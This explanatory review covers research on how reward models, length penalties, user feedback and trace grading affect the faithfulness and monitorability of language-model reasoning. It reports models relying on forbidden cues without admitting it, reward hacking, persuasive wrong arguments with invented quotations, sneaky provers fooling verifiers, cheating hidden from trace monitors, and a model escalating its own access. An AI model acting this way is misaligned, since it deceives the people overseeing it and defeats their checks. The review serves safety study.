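The most striking result on BiasQA is that training with the large reward model more than tripled the reliance gap, although the prompt asked for unbiased answers. The rates given earlier, 13.7 per cent of explanations unfaithful before training and 20.8 per cent after, probably understate the change. Before training, stereotypical answers were only 4.8 points more common with the profession than without it. If 13.7 per cent of answers moved towards the stereotype without acknowledgment, at least 8.9 per cent must have moved away from it, so many of these changes were probably just reactions to a reworded sentence. After training, a far larger share of the changes went towards the stereotype.

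One example of what a better-scoring explanation can look like comes from a sentence about a dental assistant explaining a procedure to a patient. Before training, the model chose the pronoun "she" and wrote that many cultures associate explaining with female speakers. After training, it chose "she" again but claimed that English speakers increasingly use "she" as a default pronoun. The untrained model had chosen "he", as the traditional default, when the sentence said "person" instead of "dental assistant". The claim about default pronouns sounds more neutral than the remark about women, but it explains the answer no better.

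Here the reward favoured stereotypes that the prompt had told the model to avoid, so it scored the answer wrongly as well as the explanation. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats rewards that fail to capture what developers want as a cause of less informative traces, separate from any pressure that a monitor puts on the text.

It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. Llama 3.1 solved only about 57 per cent of the maths problems without help, so copying the solution could raise its score substantially. A leading current model would solve nearly all of them and gain little from copying. It might behave the same way on problems it often fails to solve, but that would need to be tested. Both tasks also contain a single, known cue that the model is explicitly forbidden to use, which makes the conflict between looking good and being candid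 about as strong as it can be.

### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

The remedy described earlier is to tell the reward model when removing the cue changed the answer. Ferreira and colleagues call this information a *causal attribution*. For Math Book, it is the sentence "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" at the end of the response.

They tried two rules for adding the sentence. The *any-change rule* adds it whenever the two answers differ. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it also flags answers that changed by chance, which is common with a model that gets nearly half the problems wrong. The *cued-answer rule* adds it only if the original answer is the one the cue points to and the new answer isn't. This produces fewer false positives, but it requires knowing which answer the cue favours.

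With best-of-16 selection and the large reward model, a perfect remedy would bring performance down to what selection achieves without the cue:

| | No remedy | Any-change rule | Cued-answer rule | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, right answers (%) | 93.6 | 92.3 | 87.5 | 78.6 |
| BiasQA, stereotypical answers (%) | 72.4 | 65.7 | 57.5 | 51.5 |

The cued-answer rule closed 41 per cent of the gap on Math Book and 71 per cent on BiasQA, while the any-change rule closed 9 and 32 per cent. As a check, the researchers added the sentence to every response. This had almost no effect, so the reward model has to learn which responses relied on the cue.

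After preference training, the remedy gave a lower share of unfaithful explanations than ordinary training in 14 of 16 comparisons. The largest improvement was on BiasQA with majority voting, where the share was 25.0 per cent with ordinary training and 7.5 per cent with the remedy, compared with 14.1 per cent before preference training. On Math Book with majority voting, ordinary training raised the share from 27.2 to 33.9 per cent. The remedy's best result there with the large reward model was 32.5 per cent, so it undid only a small part of the increase.

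The remedy discourages reliance on the cue but does not reward disclosing it. It adds the extra sentence to every response that fails the check, including those that had already disclosed the cue. Responses that disclosed the cue and responses that didn't therefore end up with much the same admission, and the reward model gives both lower scores. Since hiding the cue no longer helps, the best policy is not to depend on it at all. The selection results are consistent with this. Under the cued-answer rule, reliance fell considerably, while acknowledgment stayed about the same, at 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7 on Math Book and 29.0 instead of 30.3 on BiasQA. Preference training did raise acknowledgment on BiasQA, but on Math Book the most probable responses acknowledged the solution slightly less often than after ordinary training.

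The developer wants the model to rely less on a forbidden cue anyway. But the remedy may have no effect on a permitted influence, such as the student's remark. A reward model that doesn't penalize the influence will give the same score whether or not the rationale discloses it, so training gives the model no incentive to disclose the influence or stop relying on it.

This method takes little extra compute because it requires only another batch of responses to the altered prompts, with no further training of the reward model or the language model. But each suspected influence requires its own altered prompts, so a developer who suspects ten influences would have to generate ten extra batches, and more to catch influences that work only in combination.

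The greater difficulty is that someone has to know what to remove. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having one language model search each prompt for features on a list of protected attributes and another rewrite the prompt without them, but people would still have to write the list.

Training on known cues might still help with unknown ones if the habit carried over. The researchers tested their Math Book models on 300 questions about software, in the same format and with solutions included. In three of four comparisons, models trained under the cued-answer rule relied on the solutions about two points less than models with ordinary training. Results varied by about as much between training runs, and the format was the same, so this is at most weak evidence that the habit carries over.

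*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result from a different kind of remedy. Its methods change the training procedure so that the answer depends more on the trace and less directly on the prompt. In one experiment, a model had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It could either fix the code or write a lookup table that returned the expected results. With the new methods, the model still learned to use lookup tables, but it disclosed them in its traces much more often. A developer could then catch the cheating by reading the traces, whereas the remedy for Math Book is meant to prevent cheating.

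### When the grader only wants fewer words

Training may remove disclosures because they add length, even if the grader does not mark them down. Developers often penalise length because long traces are slow and expensive, and Chua and Evans suggest that a strong penalty could push reasoning out of the text and into the network. In their pairs of responses with the same answer, the undisclosed version was shorter in 69 per cent of cases for the Gemini model, 73 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 82 per cent for Qwen.

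That shows which of two existing responses a length penalty would favour, not what a model learns from one. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran the training. They took three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained them on 2,223 competition maths problems, rewarding right answers and applying one of three kinds of length pressure. One method cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed limit. Another puts a target length in the prompt and penalises departures from it. The third compares each response with the others for the same problem, and adds to the reward of a right answer a multiple of

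0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

This formula gives a rough idea of how strongly the pressure to be brief discourages disclosure. If the responses to a question run from 400 to 1,200 tokens, adding a 20-token sentence such as "the user suggested C, so I'll go with that" lowers the term by 0.025, out of a full range of 1. Cutting a 200-token digression raises it by 0.25. A model under this pressure should therefore drop digressions first, and brief admissions only when little else is left to cut.

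In one test, the prompt revealed a user's views, such as through emails or browsing history, and a separate monitor model judged from the trace alone whether those views had influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues scored the monitor from 0 to 1, based on how often it caught a real influence and how rarely it raised a false alarm. The monitor's score fell by no more than 0.08 for any trained model, even with traces up to 70 per cent shorter. The shortest traces still opened with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it.

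Results were worse on medical questions under the heaviest compression, a target of 512 tokens. The cue in these questions was a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with the 512-token target lost more than 0.2. The smallest of the three dropped from 0.87 to 0.62.

The cue disappeared as a stated reason in two ways. Among one model's responses that gave the cued answer, the share in which the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue rose from 6 to 40 per cent. Where the original model had named the cue as its reason, the compressed model gave clinical reasons for the same answer. The smallest model more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on clinical grounds, for example by writing that colleagues "correctly identify"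 the answer. The share of such responses, which a word search would count as acknowledging the cue, rose from 11 to 37 per cent.

The amount by which training had shortened a model's traces predicted these losses better than the length of the traces did. One model scored 0.49 and another scored 0.83, even though the first wrote longer traces, because training had shortened the first model's traces much more. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results on length penalties. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalising word count had no consistent effect on monitoring, though their models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that penalising traces above a set length made monitoring harder in toy tasks.

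Simulatability fell more than disclosure. The fall was significant in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training method, but mainly because the models' answers became less consistent. Before training, one model diagnosed diabetes in every patient with a diabetic glucose level and almost nobody else. After training, it also diagnosed diabetes in about a quarter of samples for patients with normal glucose, while its traces for borderline patients still presented glucose as the main risk factor. No explanation could have reliably predicted those answers. Simulatability held steady or improved in the other four combinations, including one in which the traces became 65 per cent shorter.

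All this training used maths problems without cues, so leaving out an admission brought no particular reward. If a developer penalised length on prompts full of users' opinions, the penalty would select among responses more like the pairs in Chua and Evans, where the shorter response was usually the one that did not admit the cue's influence.

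## Human judges: approval, correctness and checkability

Reward models learn to imitate people's choices, so their low scores for some admissions are only indirect evidence about human judges. Other researchers have tested trained models' outputs on people, mostly to measure whether a model misleads them about correctness by getting them to accept wrong answers or doubt right ones. This is related to faithfulness, since a model that argues well for a wrong answer is often giving reasons other than those that led it there. But correctness and faithfulness are distinct, and a judge who correctly rejects an answer may still not know how the model produced it.

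One experiment tests whether preference training makes arguments for wrong answers more convincing. Experiments with users' reactions show what people reward when nobody has asked them to check anything. Prover-verifier games test whether training can make rationales checkable. None of these experiments compares a rationale with the computation behind the answer.

### More approval, hardly any more right answers

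The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model.) The experiment used a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each of two tasks. In the first task, the model gets a question about a text of roughly 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers and argues for it. In the second, it writes a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counts as correct if it passes all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

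For question answering, they trained against two reward models separately. One was specific to the task and was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments. The other was general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The program imitated people's verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

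Human evaluators then judged the results. Thirty-five people from the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the text. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after preference training.

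| Task and grader used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before / after (%) | Wrong outputs approved, before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 / 58.5 | 41.0 / 65.1 |
| Question answering, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 / 48.2 | 46.7 / 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 / 45.7 | 29.6 / 47.9 |

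The models' correctness barely changed, so the extra approval was almost entirely undeserved. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The table also allows a rough estimate of where the extra approval went. Suppose the number of right outputs stayed exactly the same. Each additional wrong output that an evaluator approves then adds one approval and one error, while each right output that an evaluator stops approving removes one approval and adds one error. The increase in wrongly approved outputs, as a share of all outputs, is therefore

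(rise in approval + rise in errors) / 2

For programming, this gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points, so nearly all the new approval went to faulty programs. For the task-specific reward model, it gives 10.8 points, which is more than the total rise in approval of 6.0 points, so evaluators must have approved about 5 points fewer right answers than before.

Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people do not explain the increase. Laziness does not explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. As a further check, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. These models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

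The trained models' arguments were more persuasive. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, it defended the same answer throughout. On a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the original model argued vaguely that publishers would benefit. The trained model gave the same wrong answer but supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

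Something similar happened with the programs, even though they came without an argument. Faulty programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while faulty programs from the original model typically failed the first. The trained model's faulty programs also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which made them harder for people to check by reading. In one case, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, and rejected the original model's, which passed 58.3 per cent.

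### Neither the model nor the reward model had the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in December 2025, and it later appeared on the blog track of the ICLR 2026 conference. They had wanted to build on the experiment and began by rerunning its code. They reproduced the training result for question answering with the general reward model, in which reward rises but accuracy does not. They then noticed that their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

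Chandna and colleagues found two causes in the code. First, both reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument to be scored. Without the story, they could not check quotations or determine which answer was true. Second, the code cut the stories down to a few hundred tokens before the model in training read them. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no for 86 to 88 per cent of them. When that information is missing, the model in training can only guess, and it can earn more reward only by arguing better for its guess.

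To fix this, they gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. That required a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't read such long texts. They also had the model reason before it answered, whereas the original model answered first. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, while in the original experiment it fell from about 52 per cent to about 50.

The repair changed three things at once, so they also ran the new model and prompts with the stories missing again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the stories made most of the difference. But accuracy did not fall, and since they define reward hacking as rising reward with *falling* accuracy, they concluded that the problem had already gone. That conclusion is too generous, because Wen and colleagues had originally described more or less the same pattern of reward rising while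 accuracy stayed flat.

The critique has other limits, most of which Chandna and colleagues acknowledge. They repaired only one of three settings. They also recruited no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would have caught the errors in the 28 per cent of answers that the repaired model still got wrong. Those errors could have become more convincing even as they became rarer. The team had a small computing budget, and each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

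They examined the programming task but did not rerun it. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. This is less drastic than losing most of a story, and they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. The programming result, in which false approvals rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent, is therefore the more reliable part of the original study, although it comes from only ten evaluators.

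Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were intentional. They wanted to imitate people with limited time, who cannot check a long text for every answer, and the human judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the whole story either. This reply has some merit, because a 5,000-token text takes about a quarter of an hour to read and their own evaluators had three minutes. But the judges in the earlier experiments had help that these reward models lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations. Imitating time-limited judges also does not justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The paper does not mention that the reward models and the answering model saw only part of the story, and it describes its training as standard practice, so readers could not have known.

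The finding that people approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained still holds despite the critique. But the critique undermines the claim that ordinary preference training causes this increase.

The critique also contains evidence about faithfulness that neither group was looking for. If a model answers B almost regardless of the question, that habit explains its answer, rather than the quotations from the story in its argument. Even before preference training, the published starting model chose B 88.5 per cent of the time. Its arguments were therefore probably unfaithful from the start, and preference training made them more persuasive. They were also post-hoc explanations, since the model named its answer first and could then give any argument for it.

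### When persuasion is the only thing left to learn

Together, the experiment and the critique suggest that pressure towards persuasion is strongest where neither the model nor the grader can tell what is true. As a hypothetical example, suppose a grader who has the story approves 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and that a more polished argument raises both rates by 15 points. A model that is right half the time gets 55 per cent approval. If it learns to be right 90 per cent of the time, approval rises to 75 per cent, a gain of 20 points, compared with 15 from polish.

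If the model can't see the story, it can't learn to answer correctly more often, so it can only make its answers more polished. If instead the grader can't see the story, right and wrong answers earn the same approval, so training doesn't reward accuracy even if the model could achieve it. Both conditions held for most questions in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task.

In the first case, when everyone has the story, training can teach the model to answer correctly, but it still rewards polished rationales that persuade people to accept wrong answers. A developer who sees accuracy rise from 49 to 72 per cent would be right to be pleased, but would still need to check what happened to the remaining errors.

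How much this matters in practice depends on the task. A grader can easily check a sum or a fact that appears in the prompt. Someone who rates a legal memorandum or a large change to a codebase in a few minutes is much closer to a reward model that can't see the story, because there isn't time to read the evidence. The model in training usually has the evidence, which makes such cases less extreme than the original experiment. If the problem is too hard for the model as well, they become like the experiment.

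Guessing may also explain why a method for detecting deception failed. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. An earlier probe had scored 99.3 per cent, where chance is 50, on programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to insert flaws. On Wen and colleagues' own model, a probe did little better than chance. A probe can detect a flaw only if the model internally represents its program as faulty. A model that sabotages a program on purpose presumably does, but one that has merely learned what sort of program gets approved may not.

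### When users' reactions are the reward

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding models based on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They say this has happened in commercial systems, but through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. Annotators have instructions and some time to check, while a user who taps an icon may be reacting to anything.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained models on one such reaction, the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the company's chatbot. They chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive one, and combined it with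 two ordinary reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then gave three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

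After the training, users gave 28 per cent more hearts, but this was only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and started to end conversations for no reason. For example, when one user greeted the model, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

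The farewells are a clear example of causal Goodhart. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have one, although the goodbye had not caused the pleasure. Once training rewarded goodbyes, the model said goodbye to people who had just typed gibberish.

Han and colleagues did not measure whether the models' claims were true or their explanations faithful, so their results bear on rationales only indirectly. Helpfulness was scored by another reward model trained on annotators' judgments, so the drop in helpfulness shows that annotators and users reward different things, but does not prove that the answers got worse. In the training data, the messages that tended to receive hearts included factual answers that people *perceived* as correct, so a reward model trained on such data learns what looks correct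 to someone who probably hasn't checked.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how commercial chatbots were repeatedly improved, found that models of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave no thumbs-up when a chatbot asked a clarifying question, but gave one to the concrete answer that came later. A model of thumbs-up ratings therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. This could plausibly affect rationales too, because a chatbot that guesses what the user means and explains itself at length appears to know, while asking would reveal that it doesn't. The thumbs-up also tended to come at the end of conversations, where flattery is common, and the reward model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had sounded earlier.

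The developers kept the reaction models to provide one of several scores for ranking sampled responses. This is safer than using them for reinforcement learning because the other scores can outweigh theirs and ranking applies weaker optimization pressure.

### The prover-verifier game

If graders with limited time reward persuasion, one remedy is to train models to write rationales that such graders can check. Researchers at OpenAI tried this on primary-school arithmetic problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large model from the GPT-4 family, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, scores them. In the main experiments the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training, which makes it a stand-in for a human who is less capable than the model. The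 game goes in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions that they know to be right or wrong, in equal numbers. It learns to score the right ones higher.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. The *helpful* prover earns reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. The *sneaky* prover earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
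3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, including the sneaky ones that fooled it, and start again with fresh copies of both models.

A trick that works in one round will therefore probably fail in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a subtler one. The helpful prover has to write solutions that a strict verifier will still accept.

The reward that worked best puts convincingness first. Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the solutions sampled with it for the same problem and role. If s is above zero, the prover gets +s when the answer fits its role and −s when it doesn't. If s is zero or less, the prover gets −1 either way. A helpful prover therefore gets −1 for a correct solution that is less convincing than average, but only −0.7 for a wrong solution with an s of 0.7.

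Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first, and it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning what a mistake looks like.

Early sneaky solutions contained blunders. In a problem where Shawna is 9 years old and her father is five times as old, a sneaky solution from the first round gives 5 × 9 as 36. A solution from a later round calculates how much paint Tom and Jerry need for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It is clearly laid out but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that figure, so the solution rounds up to four gallons instead of three and concludes that each man pays $100 instead of $75.

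The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. The researchers tested it by training separate sneaky provers to attack it. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack within the 8,000 training steps allowed. A verifier ten times smaller than those fell to some attacks until the fifth round. The method failed when the verifier was as large as the prover or 10,000 times smaller, though other training settings might have helped.

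The researchers then tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was right, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they did as well as they had with solutions from the model before reinforcement learning, although the model now solved considerably more problems.

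People's accuracy at judging the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. If both results hold, training against the same verifier can make rationales easier or harder for people to judge, depending on whether the training rewards right or wrong answers. But the sneaky result is much weaker evidence, because it comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the solutions in order, from the earliest round to the latest, over about a month. Their accuracy may have fallen because they got tired, whereas practice would have raised it and hidden part of a real decline. Kirchner and colleagues say the pilot may be flawed.

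A variant without roles is closer to ordinary preference training, because the prover's reward was just the verifier's score, whether the solution was right or wrong. The prover learned to exploit the verifier until fewer than 20 per cent of its solutions were right. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally delayed this drop in accuracy, and some verifiers eventually withstood the full training run. But the same flawed pilot found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions. So the game's success seems to depend on knowing the right answers during training, and graders don't know them in the cases where training is most likely to reward persuasion.

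### The legibility tax

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues compared the game with training that rewarded only correct answers. Rewarding only correctness produced the most accurate model, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from the less optimised model. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

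The game kept solutions readable but improved accuracy only about half as much as training for right answers alone. If that training raised accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, for example, the game would raise it to about 75. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the *legibility tax*. The model trained only for right answers gets more of them, but a developer has a better chance of spotting wrong answers from the model trained with the game.

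Part of the legibility tax may come from how Kirchner and colleagues ran the game. The helpful and sneaky provers were one network with two prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy dipped at the end of each round, perhaps because training the sneaky prover to be wrong changed the same weights. The prover also had to use the same text to solve the problem and to prove its answer to the verifier. Mathematicians usually solve a problem in one form and publish it in another, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a second model could similarly rewrite the first one's working. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) develops this idea into a game with a separate translator. The tax measured here is therefore probably an overestimate for such designs. However, these were easy problems with standard solutions, and a small verifier may be less useful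 on harder ones.

### Why a checkable rationale can be unfaithful

The theory behind the game defines checkability by two conditions. Here, h(x) is the helpful prover's solution to a problem x, and v is the verifier's verdict, which is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".

- *Completeness*: for every problem x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every prover s of the same kind, and every problem x, if s(x) is incorrect then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

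Kirchner and colleagues prove that these conditions hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first and neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The proof assumes that provers can represent any mapping from problems to solutions, so it doesn't guarantee that training real models will reach such an equilibrium.

Both conditions concern only the text the prover writes. Even a perfect verifier therefore cannot tell whether the prover worked out its answer or recalled it and then wrote valid steps, as the model asked about 8,051 did. Kirchner and colleagues treat explaining a model's reasoning and making its output legible as complementary aims, and note that a model can achieve either without the other.

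Training for checkability could add steps the model doesn't need. Before the game, the model solved the Shawna problem in two lines. After five rounds, its solution starts with a sentence about calculating Aliya's age, which the problem gives as 3. That sentence may well help a small verifier, but a GPT-4-class model hardly needs it. If someone cut it from the trace, as Lanham and colleagues cut text from theirs, the answer would very probably stay the same.

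Still, checkability rules out one harmful kind of unfaithful rationale, the kind that defends a wrong answer. If the student's C is wrong, a verifier that can spot the flaw in the chemistry will reject the rationale, so the model gets no reward for going along with the remark. But if C is right, the model can still pick it because of the remark and support it with correct chemistry, and the verifier has no grounds to reject it.

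Other decisions have no answer key. Kirchner and colleagues argue that getting a correct output matters more than understanding how the model reached it, especially when the stakes are high. This is reasonable for a proof or a bridge design, where people can judge the argument on its own. It is much less convincing when a model marks down an applicant for being a woman, because whether that decision was fair depends on what produced it.

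## When the reasoning trace itself is graded

A developer who finds mentions of a job applicant's sex in a model's reasoning traces might deduct reward for each one. Grading the trace acts on the wording of a rationale more directly than any other kind of training. Grading only the final message or the answer affects the trace indirectly, whereas this penalty applies to the same sentences an auditor would look for. The penalty changes the model's decision only if the model needs those sentences to reach it.

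Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, expects training against reasoning traces mostly to change how readily a model writes down thoughts it could have without writing. It expects less effect on the model's ability to work without written steps. For example, a model can mark an applicant down without writing "she is a woman", so that sentence would probably be among the first to disappear from the trace.

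In March 2025, OpenAI found that strong penalties for stating a bad intention can remove the statement and leave the behaviour in place.

Developers can also put some pressure on a trace without having it graded. The usual penalty on drift from the starting model covers every token the model writes, including the trace. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit the flaws, but the models learned to do so anyway. When the model trained with a drift penalty cheated, its traces did not match its output, while the traces of the model trained without one did. Perhaps the penalty discouraged sentences like "I will exploit this flaw" because the starting model would rarely have written them. But there were only two runs to compare, so the difference could be chance.

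### Aligned, orthogonal and in conflict

How much harm grading the trace does depends on what else the developer rewards. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, cite a classification by Kaufmann and colleagues based on whether the trace reward is aligned with the outcome reward, orthogonal to it, or in conflict with it.

Suppose a model writes programs and is rewarded when they pass tests. A developer might also reward traces that correctly work out what the program will do on an example. This second reward is aligned with the first, because working through an example helps the model write code that passes. A reward for writing the trace in English is orthogonal to the first, at least for a model that reasons equally well in English. The rewards conflict when the developer penalizes traces that mention cheating on the tests but still rewards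 programs that cheat successfully.

Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments on short Python problems support the prediction for the last case. According to Zhou and Tao, rewards in conflict can preserve the unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it. Other rewards are harder to classify. A length limit looks orthogonal if the model can meet it by cutting digressions, but it conflicts with the task if the model needs the space to work out its answer.

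The formula for training with a drift penalty shows why a conflict can be deceptive. Suppose honest programs pass two of five tests and earn 0.4 points, while cheating programs pass all five and earn 1 point. Before training, 80 per cent of responses are honest, 18 per cent cheat and admit it in the trace, and 2 per cent cheat without admitting it. The developer then deducts 1 point for each admission.

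| | Honest (%) | Cheats and admits it (%) | Cheats without admitting it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| β = 0.25, no deduction | 26.6 | 66.0 | 7.3 |
| β = 0.25, with deduction | 75.7 | 3.4 | 20.9 |
| β = 0.1, no deduction | 1.0 | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| β = 0.1, with deduction | 9.0 | under 0.1 | 90.9 |

At a β of 0.25, the deduction cuts cheating from 73 to 24 per cent of responses. But the traces reveal only about one in seven of the remaining cheats, compared with nine in ten without the deduction. At a β of 0.1, the model can move further from its starting behaviour, and nearly all of that reduction disappears. In both cases, a developer who counted only the cheating admitted in the traces would think it had almost vanished.

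The solution is to stop rewarding the cheating. If honest programs received as much reward as cheating ones, the same deduction at a β of 0.25 would leave unadmitted cheating at 2.4 per cent. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes training built on this idea. While testing its model Claude Mythos Preview internally, the company saw it take actions such as escalating its own access to get around obstacles. The company added training environments that penalise such actions but give no reward for finishing the task, so that they would not favour a more covert version of the same behaviour. These environments grade what the model does, and the developer need not penalise what it writes about its plans.

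### A monitor in the reward

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained models on three tasks where models could score higher by cheating, with and without a monitor's verdict in the reward. They first worked out what a monitor could learn from a trace, using *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much the trace helps predict the output when the reader already has the prompt.

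Suppose a monitor wants to know whether a program cheats. If I is the mutual information between the trace and that fact, given the prompt, then an ideal monitor can gain no more accuracy from reading the trace than

√(2 · I)

When I is 0.02 nats, reading the trace improves the monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The trace must carry some information about the output to help the monitor at all, but that alone is not enough. For example, a trace might determine a program's variable names without indicating whether the program cheats.

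Real monitors fall short of this limit in two ways. They may misread what the trace implies about the model's output, which Anwar and colleagues call the *information gap*, or they may predict the output correctly but fail to recognise it as cheating, which is *elicitation error*. The researchers expect elicitation error to account for most of the shortfall with current models. A stronger monitor would reduce that error, while the information gap would disappear if the model monitored itself, since it can predict its own output from its own trace.

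The tasks were these:

| Task | What earned the task reward | What counted as cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | Passing two visible tests | Passing them but failing a third, hidden test |
| Hard maths questions | The right answer or any negative number | Giving a wrong negative number |
| Translating theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs | Code that compiles | Code that compiles but does not state the theorem |

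The researchers made cheating likely by first training the Python model on some examples of it and by putting hints about negative numbers in the maths prompt. The models had 7 billion parameters. The monitor, another model of the same size, read the prompt and the trace but not the output.

Under the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on maths and Lean, although no grader had read the traces. Adding a reward for traces that the monitor judged honest reduced its accuracy on all three tasks. Models took longer to learn to cheat with the monitor than without it. On Python, cheating declined for about 400 of the 1,500 training steps, then returned once the model had learned to satisfy the monitor. The table of admitted and unadmitted cheating shows the same pattern, in which moderate training helps but stronger training removes the benefit.

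Anwar and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, rate the finished models' traces from 0 to 4 on *legibility* (how easily a person could follow the trace) and *coverage* (how completely it explained how the model reached its answer).

| Coverage (0–4) | Python | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Monitor reward added | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Monitor and mutual-information rewards added | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

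Legibility was above 3.9 in every case. The second row shows a surprising result: rewarding traces for satisfying the monitor made them look considerably more complete on Python and maths, while the monitor got worse at using them to detect cheating. A developer who judged the traces by such ratings would have concluded that the monitor reward had improved them. This is the clearest case so far of training that makes rationales look better but less informative about what the model does.

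### Rewarding the connection to the output

The last row of that table includes a third reward, which Anwar and colleagues proposed as a remedy. It does not ask whether a trace looks honest. For each question the model writes 16 responses, and each response earns reward according to

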